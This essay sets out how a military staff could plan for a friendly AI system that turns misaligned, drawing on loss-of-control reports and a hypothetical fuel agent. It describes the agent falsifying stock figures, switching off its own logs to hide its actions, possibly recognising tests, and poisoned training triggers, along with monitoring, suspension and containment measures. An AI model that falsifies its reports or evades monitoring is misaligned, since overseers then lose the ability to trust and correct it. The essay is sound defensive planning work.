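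The two dangers can also combine. An enemy who learned that a drone flies toward the strongest radar could lure it with a well-placed transmitter, without hacking it. War also produces unfamiliar situations, which CNAS expects to bring out hidden misalignment, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create more of them.

### The cost of delay

The objection with the most support in the Pentagon is that waiting for trustworthy AI could lead to more deaths than using imperfect AI. The department's 2026 strategy can be read this way, since it ranks the risks of "imperfect alignment" below those of moving too slowly. DefenseScoop reports that Army officials have made a similar argument about cyber agents, saying adversaries already use the technology against the United States and it is too powerful to sideline. If enemy agents can break into a network in minutes, a defender who waits for a person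 to approve each step may lose the network.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous" because of the known ways current AI fails. He founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his preference for waiting is unsurprising.

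Neither side has published an estimate of the drawbacks of a delay or how much risk it would remove. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that time pressure in smaller wars could lead armed forces to deploy misaligned systems, give them more access and make failures harder to detect. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and note that it depends partly on whether armed forces value speed over reliability and predictability.

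Planners can assume that a system could act like an enemy without delaying it much. A red team can play an agent while the real one works with narrow permissions, and Army Cyber Command already starts its agents with narrow permissions. Scharre, who also wants the military to adopt AI faster, argues in the CNAS commentary that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold it back, not rules or ethical worries. If he is right, skipping safeguards would save less time than its supporters expect. It could also lose time later, as it did in 2003, when the second Patriot shootdown led the military to take the system effectively offline for the rest of the invasion.

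The case for accepting the risk is strongest where no slower defense would work. Patriot crews still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles for that reason, even though a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. A cyber agent that defends a network under attack might qualify. An offensive agent seems less likely to, since its commanders usually choose when to launch it.

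## What a plan for a misaligned friendly system would contain

Commanders who can choose when to launch an AI agent have time to plan what they will do if it stops serving its purpose. No American military plan for that case appears to be public. In 2025, two research organizations published advice for governments and AI developers on preparing for loss of control. Existing military procedures could also supply parts of a plan.

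RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined what would happen if human oversight failed to constrain a general-purpose AI. It found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to such a failure or on the best warning signs. AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not contain such a system, especially if it had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

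The study recommends that governments agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It also recommends that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly, and prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. The study mainly covers essential services and infrastructure. A military also faces an enemy who may exploit its response.

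The fuel agent that learned to edit stock figures instead of ordering fuel shows what each part of a plan would involve. Suppose copies of it manage fuel at 20 air bases.

### Access in place of intent

A plan against an enemy relies on an order of battle, which lists the enemy's units, their strength and their locations. For a friendly system, the staff would list where it runs, what it can change, who relies on it and what it has managed to do in tests. They would leave out intent, which a normal threat assessment covers alongside capability.

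| Question | Entry for the fuel agent | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | One copy at each of 20 bases | All copies may have the same fault |
| What can it change? | Stock figures and delivery orders | It could hide a shortage or cause one |
| Who acts on its output? | Flight planners and tanker crews | Aircraft could fly to a base with no fuel |
| What can check it? | Gauges on the tanks | The agent cannot edit a gauge that people read by hand |

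Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommend a similar focus in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Because researchers disagree about which capabilities and tendencies could lead to loss of control, and at what level, the playbook concentrates on three things outside the model that policymakers can already limit. The deployment context is the task and its setting. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses less risk than one that helps the army choose targets. Affordances are what a system can use to affect the world, such as an email server or internet access. Permissions are what the system is allowed to do with those affordances.

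The playbook advises deployers to decide whether a deployment is high-stakes and to look for ways one failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, they should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible, then restrict permissions to the minimum. They should also allow for the possibility that a future model will persuade poorly informed users to give it more access. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

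Zero-trust permission records should already supply part of this inventory, though they would not necessarily show which flight planners trust the agent's figures. The main drawback of limiting the agent is that it becomes less useful, since an agent that cannot place orders by itself will be slower than one that can. The playbook predicts growing pressure to relax such limits as models improve. It recommends reviewing the limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, which for the fuel agent would include every new version of the model.

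### Degrees of severity

The staff also needs to estimate how bad a failure could be. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They used these to define three degrees of loss of control.

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a 2011 federal assessment of threats to the United States.
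- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

These categories help a national government decide which dangers deserve the most attention, but they are too coarse for a military staff. If the fuel agent left one base without fuel for a day, the incident would cost few dollars and count as a deviation, even if that base had the only aircraft that could have stopped an attack. The playbook also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, so it cannot show that a failure is quick to stop but disastrous within an hour. A staff would do better to rate each failure by the mission it could ruin and how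 much time there is to prevent that.

Stix and colleagues argue that once capable systems have enough access to cause great harm, some misalignment or malfunction will probably cause such harm eventually. They recommend keeping these systems in check indefinitely through threat modeling, testing, monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Their argument depends largely on the time span. If the chance were 1 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent over ten years and 40 percent over fifty, and better safeguards could lower the annual rate. But even a modest annual chance justifies a plan, as it does for a fire at a fuel depot.

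### Warning signs

Intelligence analysts watch for an enemy attack by listing in advance what the enemy would have to do first, such as moving fuel and ammunition forward. In this method, called indications and warning, an indicator is something that might happen, and an indication is documented evidence that it has. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI and proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behavior.

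They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research and controlled tests. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use. At level 3, incidents form consistent patterns or two indicators appear in the same system. At level 4, three or more indicators appear together or the system has done measurable harm. At level 5, controls have broken down and attempts at correction fail.

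The scale mostly describes AI in general, but a staff could adapt the rule about indicators appearing together. One sign in one copy of the fuel agent might prompt a closer look, and two might prompt suspension. The rule would work badly for the radar-seeking drone, which would show only one sign, a wrongly learned goal, however much damage it did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that systems could fail in unforeseen ways, that a system may already be in wide use by the time it reaches level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

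The plan would also have to say who monitors the system. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. On a classified military network, the developer may be unable to see what the system is doing, as Anthropic told a court about Claude, so the military would have to monitor it.

One drawback of monitoring is false alarms. If 1,000 copies of an agent ran around the clock and a monitor wrongly flagged one hour of normal work in every 10,000, analysts would get more than two false alarms a day. They could investigate that many, but a commander could not suspend every copy each time. For the fuel agent, the best warning would probably come from a person who measures the tanks once a week and compares the result with the agent's figures. This takes some labor but produces few false alarms.

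### Thresholds for acting

A staff cannot respond to every alarm in the same way, so the plan must specify the response each sign requires. Civilian rules on AI incidents offer some lessons about what to avoid. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two led only to an alert, and three were dropped.

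One of their criteria requires escalation as soon as a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been harmed yet. They contrast this with California's law on advanced AI, which counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A military plan that waited for the first attack on a friendly unit would have the same weakness. The fuel agent's false entries should count as a trigger as soon as someone finds them, before any aircraft runs short of fuel.

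Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes circuit breakers from escalation. A circuit breaker is automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. It suits accidents, which stop once people separate the interacting systems. Escalation suits an AI that is actively undermining human control. Officials authorize each step, from isolating one system to shutting down networks, and keep it in place until they have verified that the danger is over. Circuit breakers need little political support and could be installed now, whereas preparing for escalation would need approval at the level of national security policy.

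A staff would have to know which kind of incident it faces before it could choose a response. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and in the first hour the staff may not be able to tell from the evidence whether the cause is an accident, misalignment or an enemy.

### An agent that switches off its logs

Suppose the fuel agent's stock figures at one base stop matching the delivery receipts. From past experience, the staff estimates a 90 percent chance that the cause is a malfunction, a 9 percent chance that it is enemy tampering and a 1 percent chance that it is misalignment. Then the agent disables its own activity logs. The staff estimates that a malfunction would have a 1 percent chance of causing this. An intruder or a misaligned agent would have a reason to hide its actions, so the staff puts the chance at 50 percent for each. All these numbers are invented.

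The staff updates each cause's starting probability by multiplying it by the chance that the cause would disable the logs, then dividing by the sum of these products, 0.059.

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of disabling the logs | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | About 15% |
| Enemy tampering | 9% | 0.5 | 0.045 | About 76% |
| Misalignment | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | About 8% |

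A malfunction seemed almost certain before, but is now unlikely. The missing logs fit tampering and misalignment equally well, so they don't help the staff tell the two apart, and tampering is still nine times as likely as misalignment.

A staff that acted only on the most likely cause would look for an intruder, reinstall the agent from a clean backup and reconnect it. About one time in 12, that would put a misaligned model back in charge of the fuel. If the staff assumed misalignment instead, it might replace the model and leave an intruder with working passwords. The first response therefore has to work for both causes. The staff would cut the agent off from the network, cancel its credentials and those of the accounts that manage it, and save its files before anyone restarts it. Meanwhile, people would measure the fuel by hand. These steps would also do little harm if the cause were a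 malfunction.

Further evidence could show which of the two main suspects was responsible. Logs kept on other machines might show a login from outside. Technicians could compare the agent's files with the version the developer delivered, and a difference would point to tampering. They could also check whether copies of the agent at bases on separate networks have been making false entries.

The most informative test may be to run a clean copy on an isolated computer and give it the same work. Suppose the chance that the clean copy also tries to disable its logs is 0.2 if the cause was a malfunction, 0.05 if it was tampering and 0.8 if it was misalignment. If it does try, the probability of misalignment rises from 8 to about 50 percent, and the probability of tampering falls to 28 percent. If it does not, tampering rises to about 84 percent and misalignment falls to 2 percent. The result would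 be less reliable if the model can recognize a test. If an enemy had poisoned the model's training data, the clean copy would also be affected, and the tampering could look like misalignment until someone found the trigger.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, for which planners have almost no data. If the staff had started with 5 percent for misalignment and 86 percent for malfunction, the missing logs would have raised the probability of misalignment to about 32 percent. A staff could reasonably argue for either starting point, so the plan should not depend on choosing the right one.

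### Someone with the authority to suspend it

Isolating one copy is easy to justify, but suspending the agent at the other 19 bases is not. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that suspension would prevent harm only if the model is misaligned. If the probability of misalignment is 8 percent, suspending the agent everywhere is worthwhile only if the harm this might prevent is about 11 times as great as the harm a needless suspension would do. If the clean copy repeats the behavior, the two harms need only be about equal. If it does not, the harm prevented would have to be about 50 times as great.

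The plan should name the person who makes that judgment. The Pentagon's "governable" principle for AI does not specify who may switch off a model that several commands share. Gruetzemacher proposes requiring more senior approval for more severe steps. For the fuel agent, the officer on watch might have authority to suspend one copy, the base commander to suspend everything the agent does on that base, and a single named officer to suspend the model everywhere. Each would need a deputy in case an incident begins while that officer is asleep or out of contact.

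The officer responsible for the whole fleet should probably not be the one whose operations depend on it most, for the same reason that test ranges can give a safety official the power to end a flight. But an officer with no stake in the operation might suspend the model too readily. One compromise is to let the safety officer suspend it for a few hours, after which the operational commander would have to confirm the decision or reverse it in writing.

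These officers would need technical advice quickly. CNAS (2025) urged the federal government to build its capacity to respond to AI incidents. In 2026 CNAS proposed giving outside experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on standby through existing contracts with AI developers. This would be cheaper than hiring them. But an expert from the company that built the model might be reluctant to conclude that it was misaligned, so the plan could require a second opinion from a competitor or an independent laboratory.

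### Isolation and recovery

Armed forces already know how to isolate a hacked computer, remove the intruder and restore service. Gruetzemacher applies a similar sequence to AI and stresses that people must remove the threat before they relax containment. Otherwise they return to the conditions in which the incident began. Removing a capable agent means checking that no other copies are still running and that it has left no accounts or programs that could restart it.

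Restoring a backup of a misaligned model would not help, so the staff could go back to an earlier version without the same fault or switch to another developer's model. Retraining could take weeks or longer. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone. The fuel agent might spend a month recommending orders for a person to approve, without being able to edit the stock figures. The agent would still be of some use, but the base would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for.

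Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, disconnecting the system if someone compromises the breaker. That is sensible for fuel records but could be disastrous for an air-defense battery under missile attack, where disconnecting the system may kill more people than leaving it on. For each weapon, the staff would have to decide in peacetime which failure is worse, and the answer might change with the situation. A battery might disconnect by default when many friendly aircraft are in the air and few missiles are expected, as in Iraq in 2003, and stay on by default during a heavy attack.

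The framework's most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids to stop an AI that threatens humanity, are far beyond what a military staff could authorize. But the same principle applies on a smaller scale, where a commander will find it easier to order a shutdown if the force can function without the system.

### Fighting without the system

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, though not prompted by misalignment, showed how hard it can be to give up a model. Ma (2026) reported for Fortune that President Trump allowed six months for the removal because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies permitted to work in classified settings. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon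 Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

The department would get no such notice that a model was misaligned. If it had discovered in March that Claude was dangerous, it would have had to choose between continuing to use Claude in a war for at least another month and doing without it.

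The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers. On May 1 it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. This reduces the danger CNAS describes, that one family of models will dominate national security work and a single fault will affect all of it. CNAS recommends that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that they can use one company's model to check another's.

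Having seven contracts does not provide a fallback if every base still runs its fuel system on the same model. A second model has to be connected, tested and familiar to the people who would use it. It may also share some of the first model's faults, since developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. A shared fault could then cause a common-cause failure across models from different companies. For the most important tasks, the fallback should therefore work without AI.

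Practicing without the agent need not reduce output much. Suppose a base can launch 60 flights a day with the fuel agent and 40 when people do the work by hand. If the base practices without the agent one day a month, it loses 20 flights out of about 1,800, or roughly 1 percent. Keeping enough trained people to do the job may be the larger burden, because replacing them was probably one reason for buying the agent. Some tasks have no manual fallback. People cannot intercept a ballistic missile by hand, so planners would have to use a different automated system or accept the risk.

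### Shutdowns that an enemy provokes

A plan that suspends a system on suspicion also gives an enemy a way to disable it. If an enemy learns that switching off one agent's logs will get every copy suspended, it only has to break into one base. It could do so the night before an attack, and the defenders would shut down their own fuel planning. In the example, tampering was the most likely explanation for the missing logs, so a rule that automatically suspended every copy would mostly help the enemy.

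To keep an intruder from provoking a fleet-wide shutdown, the plan should make automatic responses local and require other evidence before anyone suspends the whole fleet. That evidence should come from a source the intruder could not easily reach, such as the fuel gauges or a copy on a separate network. The staff should also keep the exact triggers secret, as it does with the rules of engagement. These measures don't remove the risk, because a patient enemy might break into several bases. A good fallback helps most, since an enemy gains little if the shutdown cancels a third of the flights for a day, but much more if it stops them all.

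A commander who has seen two false alarms may make the opposite mistake, assuming that the third is an enemy trick and leaving a misaligned agent running. A time limit on each investigation would help, with the system suspended by default if nobody has found an explanation by then.

### Reporting and rehearsal

Staffs can improve their starting odds only if they learn from one another's incidents, and civilian records can easily leave out military cases. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to a case of military AI targeting, the case was excluded at the second step because their framework follows the exemptions in existing regulation. A military would need its own system for recording incidents, and the incident repository proposed in Congress could provide one.

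Two of their other criteria would be worth copying. One groups incidents that share a root cause, so that a small discrepancy at each of 20 bases would count as one large problem instead of 20 trivial ones. The other covers near misses. They cite civil aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. A no-blame rule would be hard to reproduce in a chain of command, but without one, officers who expect punishment for deploying a faulty agent will have a strong reason to record a misalignment as a malfunction.

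Other countries have taken some steps toward planning. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The plan covers emergencies in general and does not show how the Chinese military would handle its own systems. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members, several levels above the officers who would have to isolate an agent.

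Rehearsal takes time from other training, and the plan would slow the adoption of AI somewhat. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that such precautions can be a competitive advantage. If AI accidents become common, a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how much harm the accidents do, so a country that adopts AI later but handles failures better could overtake one that started first. The argument is more convincing for an economy, which has decades to catch up, than for an army, which could lose a war in its first month. But the precautions matter for an army too, because one that cannot function for a month after suspending a single model is also poorly placed to win.

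The easiest rehearsal would be to switch off the fuel agent without warning on an ordinary day and time how long the base's staff take to notice, find the officer with authority and start measuring the tanks. In some drills the agent should turn out to be sound, so that the staff also practice turning it back on.
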